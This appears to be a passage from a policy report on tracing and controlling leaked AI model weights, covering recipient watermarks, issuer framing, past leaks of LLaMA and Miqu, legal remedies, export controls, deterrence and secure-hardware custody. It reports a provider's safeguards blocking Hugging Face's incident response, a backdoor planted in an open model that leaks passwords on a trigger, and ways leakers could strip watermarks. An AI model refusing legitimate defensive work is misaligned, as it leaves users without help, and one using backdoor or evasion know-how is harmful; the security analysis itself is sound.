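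Investigators would then turn to ordinary evidence, such as access logs, network traffic, the time of the first upload and the account that made it. Logs are less useful against an administrator who can edit them, so the laboratory should send a copy of its logs to a system that its own staff cannot alter. The issuer could also give each employee a separately marked copy of the component, but that would create more copies to steal.

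### How an issuer could frame a laboratory

An issuer that knows every code can fake a leak. It could put the code for copy 137 into a new file, upload the file anonymously and pretend to discover it. It might do this to discredit a critic or to conceal a leak by its own staff. Pfitzmann and Waidner describe this weakness in conventional fingerprinting, where the seller could have fabricated anything it finds in a leaked copy.

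With Tardos codes, a dishonest issuer can frame a laboratory without faking a file. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows that the issuer can wait for a real leak and then change its own records. A laboratory's score depends on how likely each of its symbols was to appear, and only the issuer knows those probabilities. If a symbol had a 90% chance of appearing, sharing it with the leaked copy adds 0.33 points to the laboratory's score. If the issuer later claims that the chance was 10%, the same symbol adds 3 points.

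The false records can look normal because the issuer picks positions at random and draws their new probabilities from the distribution it was supposed to use originally. On average, this raises the score at positions where the laboratory agrees with the leaked copy and lowers it by the same amount where it does not. But an innocent laboratory may agree at three-quarters of the positions because many symbols are common, so its total score tends to rise. In an example with 1,000 positions and three colluders, changing 20% to 30% of the probabilities pushed innocent buyers above the colluders' original scores.

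Registered commitments prevent the issuer from rewriting its records. Before sending out any copies, the issuer combines the codes and secret probabilities with a long random number, hashes the result and files the hash with the certifier. The random number stops anyone from guessing the contents. After a leak, the issuer reveals all three to a judge, who recomputes the hash to check that nothing has changed. But the issuer still knows the genuine code for copy 137 and can put it into another file.

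### Hiding the code from the issuer

Cryptographers introduced asymmetric fingerprinting in 1996 to stop sellers from making up evidence. The buyer contributes a secret to the marking process, and the seller never sees the finished copy. If the seller later finds that copy in circulation, it can extract proof of redistribution, which it could not have produced alone. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000) compare this proof to a signature on the words "I redistributed" that only the buyer could have computed.

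In some of these schemes, the accused buyer has to take part in the trial to deny the charge. Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that a buyer might have forgotten the necessary password, or died without passing it on. They prefer schemes in which the arbiter needs only the seller's proof. For certified downloads, that would also help if the laboratory had closed before the leak was discovered.

Tardos codes make this harder, because the issuer must control how common each symbol is without learning which symbols a laboratory receives. Charpentier and colleagues propose letting the laboratory pick an encrypted item for each position without seeing its contents. For a position where a 1 should have a 10% chance, the issuer could encrypt 100 items, ten containing a 1 and 90 containing a 0. It publishes them in a directory that nobody can change afterwards. The laboratory chooses one, and an exchange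 of encrypted keys lets it open only that item without revealing its choice.

The laboratory later reveals some bits of its code, but doesn't know which ones the issuer has learned. After a leak, the issuer uses these bits to draw up a list of suspects for a judge. The issuer cannot forge the laboratory's complete code because it never learned the other bits.

The issuer also needs to embed a code that it cannot read. For content such as images, Charpentier and colleagues suggest preparing two versions of each block and combining them under encryption, so that the laboratory can decrypt only the version that matches its secret bit. Doing this for billions of weights would take far more computation, especially if the mark required fine-tuning. The issuer could not test the finished copy before sending it, which is a serious drawback because some watermarks reduce performance.

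In asymmetric fingerprinting, the guarantee that Pfitzmann and Waidner define for honest buyers applies only if the buyers keep the purchased item secret. If someone steals copy 137 from a laboratory and leaks it, the proof will still implicate the laboratory.

A simpler option is to have an independent custodian generate the codes and mark the copies on its own machines, using a model the issuer supplies. The issuer would never learn which code belonged to which laboratory, so it could not frame a particular laboratory without the custodian's help. The custodian would need good security, since it would briefly hold every marked copy and could leak one itself.

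### ZK-Trace

ZK-Trace, a system that Karim and colleagues described in September 2026, combines Tardos codes, registered commitments and a way for recipients to prove their identity. It is for a network of stations that detect interference with satellite navigation signals and train a shared model by federated learning. Each station receives its own marked copy of the model. A leaked copy could help an attacker find jamming signals that the model misses.

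Before any dispute, the registry commits to each station's code, and a judge holds the information needed to open the commitment. Each station also keeps a secret credential. In a dispute, the station can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has the credential without revealing it. This prevents others from posing as the station, but it doesn't show whether the station leaked its copy, because a station that did so would also have a valid credential.

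When investigators recover a code, the software calculates an upper limit on the chance that the code would falsely implicate an innocent station. The limit is specific to that code, so it does not rely on assumptions about which bits the leaker damaged. If a station's score passes the threshold but the limit is too high, the result counts only as a lead.

Karim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated network of ten stations and on a standard set of small photographs. Under this stricter rule, the system identified the right recipient for all 160 single copies. When two recipients' copies were averaged together, it named at least one of the two in 712 of 720 cases and never named an innocent recipient. An older type of anti-collusion code, in the style of DeepMarks, falsely implicated someone in half of the combinations tested.

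These results come from small classifiers, and the ten simulated stations used data from a single measurement campaign. Marking also lowered the copies' accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. An alternative mark, read from the model's internal signals, lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on the navigation data and 6.1 on the photographs. It survived all 20 runs in which a new model learned to copy those signals, but none of the 20 in which the new model learned only from the original model's answers.

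A leaker who knows its own code can also try to reverse the mark. Karim and colleagues tested an attack that did this to one type of mark while scrambling the other. With as much training as the issuer had used for marking, five of 20 copies escaped detection. With twice as much, all 20 escaped. With four times as much, the marks were so thoroughly reversed that the system flagged all 20 as tampered with. The attacker in this test could not see the score, but one who found the right amount of training could probably escape.

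Above all, ZK-Trace assumes that the party holding the codes is honest. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that this party could embed a registered code in another copy. They say independent proof of delivery would require more safeguards, including a receipt signed by the recipient. Even a receipt would show only that the laboratory received copy 137, not that the laboratory leaked it.

### How investigators get hold of a suspect model

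Investigators are in the best position when the weights are in a public file, because they can download it, record its hash and repeat the test as often as they need. They should also save the page and upload history at once, since these may disappear before anyone has finished reading the watermark.

If the model runs behind an online service, investigators can only query it. The operator might replace the model after noticing the test questions, so investigators should record every question and answer with an independent witness present. A match would not necessarily mean that the weights had leaked, because the service might be using a stolen password to secretly pass questions to copy 137 on the hospital laboratory's own server.

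A court or regulator may be able to make the operator hand over the file, though courts may have little power over an operator in another country. Liu and colleagues expect owners to use queries for a preliminary check and rely mainly on the weights. They say parties commonly obtain weights in commercial copyright disputes, and they also suggest buying a suspect copy on the grey market. An operator under a court order could hand over a different model, so an examiner should check that the file reproduces the answers recorded earlier.

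Investigators may never find a leaked copy that someone uses privately. A criminal group could run the hacking model on its own server and expose only the resulting attacks, which contain no weights to examine. Investigators will therefore tend to trace leaks by people who published the file or offered it as a service. Even if an issuer finds no leaked copies, at least one of its 200 recipients may still have leaked the model.

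### What an independent examiner would need

The issuer leaves a sealed copy of the register with the certifier. That copy should also record the reading key, the threshold and the software version, so the examiner can check that nobody changed the test to fit a suspect. The examiner also needs the signed delivery receipt, the hash of the copy as issued, and a record of everyone who has handled the suspect file since investigators obtained it.

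*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* recommends that watermarking systems report their false-positive rates and how well they survive a defined set of changes, and that outsiders be able to reproduce the results. The paper concerns output watermarks, but the same requirements would suit recipient watermarks. It cites the testing of cryptographic products in the United States, where accredited private laboratories run the tests and a government agency validates the results. With accredited testing, a court could rely on independent results rather than the issuer's own account of its watermark.

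The examiner should test the suspect file blind, mixed with unrelated models and copies marked for other recipients. This can expose faulty software or an examiner who reports matches too readily, but it can't confirm a false-match rate as low as one in 30 million. If 1,000 unrelated models produce no matches, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Any lower figure assumes that the codes were random and secret, so the examiner must inspect how the issuer generated and stored them.

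The accused laboratory needs its own expert, who should be able to repeat the analysis with the same key and software. Because the key must stay secret, the expert would have to work under a confidentiality order. The issuer should retire the secret questions used in the case, since more people would know them.

The examiner should report separately how strong the evidence is that the file came from the issuer's model, that it came from copy 137, and that a particular person released it. The examiner should also state how many models and codes investigators tested, how many ways they tried to read the file, and who else had copy 137 or could recreate it. If nobody has examined the issuer's own servers and logs, the examiner should not name the laboratory as the source of the leak.

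## What happened when restricted weights leaked, and what can a trace still achieve?

At least three language models have appeared on public sites while their developers were still restricting access: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, a Mistral model known as Miqu in January 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Mistral publicly attributed its leak to a customer's employee. Meta does not appear to have named a source for either of its own.

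### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Academic researchers, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society could apply to download the models, and Meta approved applicants case by case. Applicants had to accept a non-commercial licence, which Meta said was partly meant to prevent misuse, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. LLaMA is therefore the closest of the three cases to certified download.

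The restriction lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that somebody posted a torrent of the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March. People using a torrent pass parts of the file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop, somebody also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own GitHub page for the model.

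The leaker may have been easy to trace. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained a unique identifier that Meta used to track down leakers. Meta does not appear to have confirmed this, and the magazine saw no sign of action against anyone in the first few days. If the identifier was in a separate file and not in the weights, a more careful leaker could have deleted it.

Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness well. It also asked websites to remove copies. GitHub told one user that Meta considered their upload an unauthorised distribution, and the user's repository went offline. In June, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to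 prevent abuse.

The restriction still hindered people who obeyed it. Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, but they held back the weights of their version, Alpaca, while they discussed the matter with Meta. As *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out, people with bad intentions could meanwhile use the leaked model.

### Miqu, January 2024

Miqu appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face with no explanation of its origin. Some users thought Mistral was secretly publicising a new model, while others suspected an employee or customer of leaking it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then attributed the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported. He said the file was a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2,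 but Miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early user tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

This is the only one of the three cases in which the developer has confirmed a watermark, but it is weak evidence that recipient watermarks work. Mensch did not explain how Mistral identified the source or say whether each customer's copy carried a different mark. Only a few customers had early access, so Mistral might have found the employee by asking those customers.

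Users were mostly delighted. In *Might consider attribution*, a Hugging Face discussion of a proposed change to the leaked model's page, many replies treated Mensch as the one who had proposed it. They thanked him, asked for the unquantised weights and jokingly suggested an "apache-2.0-but-leaked" licence, after a common open-source licence. Mistral does not appear to have announced any penalty for the customer or its employee. It may have seen little reason to pursue them, because the model was old and, in Mensch's words, Mistral had distributed it "quite openly".

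### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

There is less evidence for this leak. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter, reported that the model had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before its official release. It is not publicly known who had access then. Meta's staff would have had it, and partners preparing to host the model may have too.

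Meta published the weights on 23 July, so finding the source could at most have prevented the next early leak. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks the model third of the 67 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release, but 162nd of the 240 Epoch tracks now. A leaked model can quickly lose its commercial value, although any dangerous abilities remain.

### How much can three cases show?

No leak of restricted weights from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been widely reported, but developers have lost control of other material. In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included draft announcements of an unreleased model, but not its weights. A similar mistake on an issuer's download server could expose the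 original weights, which carry no watermark.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often restricted weights leak. Nobody has a full count of the models that developers have shared privately, and a theft goes uncounted if the thief keeps the model secret. We therefore can't tell whether the lack of known leaks since 2024 reflects better security, fewer restricted downloads or better-hidden theft.

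The cases are more informative about what happens after a leak. A single leaked copy was enough to end Meta's restriction on LLaMA, and Miqu's quantised file was good enough to attract users. But none of the developers vetted recipients as strictly as the pathogen programme does, or shared a model nearly as dangerous as the hypothetical hacking model. People might be more reluctant to leak a model that could shut down a hospital, and the police might take more interest in such a leak.

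### What the issuer can do after a trace

Suppose copy 137 of the hacking model appears on a file-sharing site. The watermark points to the six-person laboratory that protects hospitals, and access logs show that one of its employees uploaded the file. The issuer can now take several steps:

- **Revoke trusted status.** This stops further downloads, but the laboratory's existing copy still works.
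- **Warn other issuers.** They can suspend pending downloads and check which other components the laboratory holds. The warning should state how strong the evidence is and name the employee only if the evidence supports it.
- **Request takedowns.** The issuer asks repositories and search engines to remove copies and links.
- **Sue on the contract.** The laboratory promised not to pass the model on, so the issuer can seek compensation or a court order to delete whatever copies it still has.
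- **Refer the case for prosecution.** The police can seize computers and question people, which the issuer cannot do.

Most of these steps target the laboratory or its employee, who can no longer control the leaked file. If 1,000 people downloaded it on the first day, punishing the employee does not remove their copies.

A takedown can remove a copy only if the issuer knows where it is and the host cooperates. A repository can block exact duplicates by their hash, but it needs another way to recognise altered versions. Removing the easiest links to find may still be worthwhile, since it makes the model harder to find for people who don't know where else to look. Takedowns are most useful in the first hours, before many people have copied the file.

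The issuer should also warn organisations that could be attacked using the model. It could run its own copy against widely used software and report any flaws to the software's makers, so they can fix them before someone with the leaked model finds them. Neither step depends on a trace, so the issuer can start as soon as it finds the leak, long before anyone has examined the laboratory's logs.

### Contracts, copyright and takedowns

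If the issuer can prove that the laboratory broke the agreement, a contract claim is fairly straightforward, but the issuer's own loss is harder to prove. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the damage. The agreement could set damages in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the harm. A six-person company may also be unable to pay. If the issuer wins $10 million from a company with $300,000 and no insurance, it recovers at most $300,000.

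People who download the leaked file have signed no agreement with the issuer, so the issuer needs a right that binds them without one. Copyright could do this, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. American copyright protects human authorship, and an automated process sets the values of a model's weights. A developer can reply that people chose the data and designed the training. The takedown of LLaMA did not settle the question, because GitHub could comply without a court ruling on Meta's claim.

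American takedown law encourages this kind of caution, because a website that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice can avoid liability for what its user uploaded. If the user objects, the site normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. An issuer can therefore often get a file removed quickly without proving that it owns a copyright, but a determined uploader may force it to prove ownership in court. A repository can also remove a dangerous file under its own rules, whoever owns it.

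Trade secret law may help against the employee, and against a buyer who knew the file was stolen. The issuer would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and its vetting records and signed agreements would be useful evidence. But it is hard to argue that a file is still secret once it is widely available. A prosecutor could also have difficulty with a hacking charge, because the laboratory had authorised the employee to open the file.

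### Export controls on weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The rule applied to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ computer operations, but excluded published weights and closed models that took less computing to train than the most powerful published one. Officials believed that no model yet met the criteria.

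These criteria measured how much effort went into training a model rather than how dangerous it was, so a small specialised hacking model could have fallen outside the rule even if it could break into many hospitals' computer systems.

In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply with the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency.

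The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that BIS removed the control on weights with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS removed a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The new restrictions concern advanced chips, and BIS (2026) says they should stop foreign users from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries' data centres. They could make it harder for some recipients of a leaked model to run it on a large scale, but they do not forbid sending them the file.

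The government can still restrict an individual model by writing to its developer. When Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on two existing powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if the risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia is unacceptable. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to apply export law to an AI model this way and to treat access to a model as an export.

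Such a letter could be a problem for certified downloads. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the June order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. A laboratory might therefore not know that its copy was restricted, and a letter addressed to the issuer might not bind the laboratory. In the download agreement, the issuer should promise to pass on any restrictions it may legally disclose, and the laboratory should agree to follow them. Sending the file to a forbidden recipient would then at least breach the laboratory's contract.

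### When does the threat of a trace deter a leak?

Even if a trace can't recall the copies, the prospect of one might stop somebody from leaking the model in the first place. In the simplest version of this argument, a person decides not to leak when:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of being identified and punished, L is the penalty, and G is what the person gains by leaking. Deterrence depends on what the person believes these values to be, so a watermark can't deter someone who doesn't know about it.

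The watermark affects only part of p, the chance that a leaker is punished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the issuer has a 60% chance of finding the leaked copy, the mark has an 80% chance of still being readable, investigators then have a 50% chance of identifying the right person, and a court has a 50% chance of punishing them. Multiplying these gives p = 0.12. A perfect watermark would raise p only to 0.15, because it would not improve the other three steps.

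**A paid insider** fits the formula best. If fines, prison and lost earnings are together equivalent to losing $500,000, the expected penalty is 0.12 × $500,000 = $60,000. An insider who weighs only the money would refuse a bribe of $40,000 but accept $200,000. To deter the larger bribe at the same p, the penalty would have to exceed about $1.7 million.

The insider may also be able to lower p by selling to a private buyer who keeps the model off public sites. The chance that the issuer finds it might then be 5% instead of 60%, which would cut the expected penalty to $5,000. Fine-tuning or merging the model before the sale could reduce the expected penalty further by damaging the mark. The threat of a trace therefore deters an insider more from posting the model publicly than from selling it quietly to a criminal group.

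**A careless employee** might copy the weights to a home computer to save an hour, without intending to leak them. Suppose that hour is worth $50, the shortcut has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, and the employee would lose $50,000 if investigators traced the leak to them. With p at 0.12, the expected penalty is 60 cents, so the threat of a trace has almost no effect.

Punishing the shortcut itself works much better. If log checks catch one shortcut in 20 and each one caught costs the employee $2,000, the expected penalty per shortcut is $100, which is more than the hour it saves is worth.

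A laboratory has more to lose than an individual employee, but the risk of being traced may not deter it enough either. With the earlier figure of a 0.5% chance of a leak each year, and a 48% chance that the issuer finds the copy and reads its mark, a $1 million penalty costs the laboratory an average of $2,400 a year, which would not justify spending much on security. Losing trusted status could matter far more to a laboratory whose business depends on the model, but the certifier would still need to inspect laboratories and require safeguards.

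**An ideological leaker** may believe that everyone should have the model. Their gain isn't financial, so a penalty can't easily outweigh it. Somebody who expects the release to help millions may accept prison. They may even want to be identified, in which case a better watermark doesn't make leaking less appealing. One user in the Miqu discussion jokingly asked for the employee's name so that people could credit them. The threat of prison will still frighten some people with strong opinions about openness, but it won't deter the most committed.

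**A state** has little to fear from the issuer's remedies. Its intelligence service can run a stolen model in secret, so p, the chance of being caught, is close to zero, and its officers may never enter a country that would prosecute them. Other governments could impose sanctions or expel its diplomats, but they would need evidence that the state was responsible, which a watermark can't provide. A state can also overcome an insider's fear of punishment by offering a very large payment and a safe place to live.

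Theft defeats the argument in another way, because the mark in a stolen copy identifies the victim, so the thief's chance of punishment hardly changes. If the certifier punishes every traced leak equally, a laboratory that discovers a theft also has a reason to hide it. If reporting the theft brings a certain penalty of $1 million, but staying silent carries only the 48% chance of the same penalty, silence saves the laboratory $520,000 on average.

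The certifier can reverse this by charging much less for a theft that the laboratory reports promptly. If the charge were $100,000, reporting would cost the laboratory far less than the $480,000 it could expect to lose by hiding the theft. The issuer would then hear about the theft in time to warn the hospitals and repair the flaws the model can find.

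## Is certified download better than hosted access or open release?

Penalties cannot bring back a leaked file, so a developer might prefer to keep the hacking model on its own servers and let the 200 laboratories use it there. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the developer might as well publish its own. Certified download is a compromise between these options, so it is worthwhile only if it allows something useful that neither hosted access nor open release allows.

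### The case for hosted access

As Shevlane argued, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor their use and withdraw access. It can also improve safeguards for every user at once and still publish the weights later.

Microsoft and NVIDIA both favour open weights but accept in joint guidance that publishing them gives up much of this control, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A hospital that downloads a model may have to supply the filters and monitoring that a hosted service would include.

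### The case for open release

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. One new Chinese model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, published an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI had joined them by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

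The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own, and let organisations control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find and fix problems that a closed developer would miss. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

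That same month, for example, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model to respond to a break-in by AI agents from OpenAI, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

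Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes them. His second is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier here because nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. He supports three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

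He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some areas and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that attackers could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence takes years. Both sides have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells hosted access.

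The signatories' comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. Programmers can find flaws in source code by reading it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model. A trigger made the altered model reveal a project's passwords and keys. The researchers thought almost none of the security tools companies now use would detect the backdoor.

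Developers of open models could also do more testing themselves. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's developer had followed all four of the evaluation approaches the paper checked for, and most had followed none.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting weights may push dangerous activity where nobody can see it. People who can't get a model legitimately may find an informal copy, depend on a foreign cloud company, or switch to a provider in a country with weaker rules. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those host any with the graphics chips that large models need. Elsewhere, downloading a small published model may be the only way to use modern AI without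 sending data abroad.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both suggest that people evade restrictions. They don't suggest that restricting a few very dangerous models would increase total harm, because most people would still have ordinary open models. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and expects less displacement when people have a supervised alternative, which certified download could be.

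### The case for certified download

Certified download suits people whose work requires their own copy but not an open release. The six-person laboratory tests hospital networks that have no internet connection, so it can't send questions to the developer's server. Other users have data that a law or contract forbids them to share. A laboratory with its own copy can also keep working if the developer changes the model, goes bankrupt, or receives a government order like the one that made Anthropic disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

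If a copy leaks, however, the public may get the danger of an open release with less of the scrutiny.

### Weights that run only with permission

Another option is to give users protected weights that work on their own machines, but only with the developer's permission. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines this goal formally. The name stands for open-access (people can run the model locally), monetisable (its owner can charge for each use) and loyal (it works only within the owner's rules).

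Call the original model M and a user's question x. The user computes h(x), a code that depends on the question, and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, it combines the code with a secret key k to produce a permission token:

p = σ(h(x), k)

The user then gives x and p to the protected model. If the token is valid, the model's answer must differ from M(x) by at most a small amount, ε_utility. If the token is invalid, the answer must differ from M(x) by more than a larger amount, ε_robust. The protection may increase the computation required by at most a set fraction.

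The scheme must also prevent someone who can inspect and change everything in the file from building a separate model that works without tokens, or from forging a token for a new question. A simple password check fails because the attacker can delete it. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model.

Cheng and colleagues prove that perfect protection is impossible if the attacker has unlimited computing power and can get unlimited questions approved, because the answers eventually contain enough information to reconstruct the model. They also show that the goal is achievable in principle if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, works for the model and nobody can forge the tokens.

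A third result implies a limit on how many approved answers each user can safely have. The number of answers an attacker needs to copy the model grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the error the attacker will accept, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The owner has to keep every user below the number needed to copy the model, which could be a problem for a laboratory that runs the model all day.

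Each way of building such a model relies on a different assumption. Ordinary program scrambling adds almost no computation, but a determined attacker may undo it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, has a solid mathematical basis but often makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Secure hardware is much faster, but the owner must trust its manufacturer.

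OML 1.0, a system built by Cheng and colleagues, detects unreported use of a model but does not stop anybody from running it. They train the model to give set answers to secret questions, and found that a seven-billion-weight model could learn about 1,000 of these with almost no loss of accuracy. Companies that offer the model as a service promise to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send them the secret questions anonymously. A company that gives the set answer but hasn't reported the use loses its deposit. If a company hides 5% of its use, 100 questions have a 99.4% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95^100). But inspectors can't send questions to a model that somebody runs in private.

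Even an ideal OML scheme would give the owner less information than hosted access does. The code h(x) can conceal the question, so the owner could refuse a suspended user but could not tell whether an approved user was asking how to repair a network or attack it.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Of these approaches, secure hardware is the closest to practical use with large models. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells such systems, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also produce an attestation, signed evidence of what software is running there.

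With the hacking model, the process would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights. The developer and a custodian, which could be the certifier, sign a list of the software and hardware that may unlock them. The laboratory downloads the encrypted file.
2. The laboratory starts the approved software, which asks the custodian's key service for a single-use challenge.
3. The hardware signs a reply containing the challenge, a code that identifies the software, and a temporary public key.
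4. The key service checks the signatures, the software and the age of the reply. If they are all acceptable, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that running software can read.
5. The software has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop and erase the key.

If an employee steals a watermarked model, the copy still works, but the watermark helps investigators identify the laboratory it came from. WCM is meant to keep a stolen copy encrypted so that it doesn't run. The certifier could also disable the laboratory's existing copy by refusing to renew its permission, which is impossible with an ordinary download.

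So far, the evidence that WCM works comes from OPAQUE itself. The company says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). If so, that is important progress. Cheng and colleagues had ruled out secure hardware for large models, saying no suitable graphics chips were on sale.

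Outsiders can't confirm this by running the public demonstration. Its 91 tests check the software's logic using invented certificates and do not verify signatures from a graphics chip. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes another example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service released a placeholder key to the approved software, then withheld the key when he changed the software's identifying code. The example loaded no weights and used no secure hardware. Siddique acknowledges these limits and says that passing the tests is not independent certification.

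### What secure hardware has to trust

The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because an attacker who extracts the chip's signing key can produce attestations that look genuine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes proof of what software is running from proof of who physically controls the machine. It reports that in 2025 somebody built hardware to exploit weaknesses that specialists already knew about. Physical attacks matter more for certified download than for hosting, because the laboratory has the server in its own building and can spend as long as it likes attacking it. WCM is therefore more promising against a careless employee than against a state.

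The developer also has to trust the approved software. Siddique points out that an attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Users can export the unencrypted weights if the software has a function for doing so. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* likewise says that its secure system doesn't protect against flaws in the application.

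The laboratory also gives up some freedom, because it can fine-tune the model or study its internal signals only if the approved software allows this. An isolated network can't contact the key service, but Gomes describes licences that the hardware checks offline, which staff could renew by bringing in a new one. Infrequent renewals would suit the hospital laboratory, but they would also let a suspended laboratory keep using its copy for longer.

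Because secure hardware can fail, the developer should still put a recipient watermark in the weights before encrypting them.

### How soon will an equivalent be public?

In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on its general capabilities index, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber abilities, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

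A newer estimate is shorter. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and another open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on one financial research test. These estimates use different tests, so they don't prove that the lag is shrinking.

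If the hacking model is the best of its kind, the 200 laboratories might therefore have about half a year's head start, which could be long enough to repair many flaws. Such a short period also makes a leak less likely before the restriction loses its purpose. If each laboratory has a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one leak within six months is about 39% with 200 laboratories, or 5% with only 20. But a certifier that takes four months to approve its first users would waste most of the head start, while a developer with a hosted service could admit them in days.

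An average lag is a poor guide to specialised components. Data from new experiments on a dangerous virus, for example, might have no public equivalent for many years. The lag could also grow if leading companies stop publishing their weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026.

Hosting a model doesn't necessarily preserve the lead either. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, competitors are using some hosted models to build the open models that will match them.

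### Who really needs a copy?

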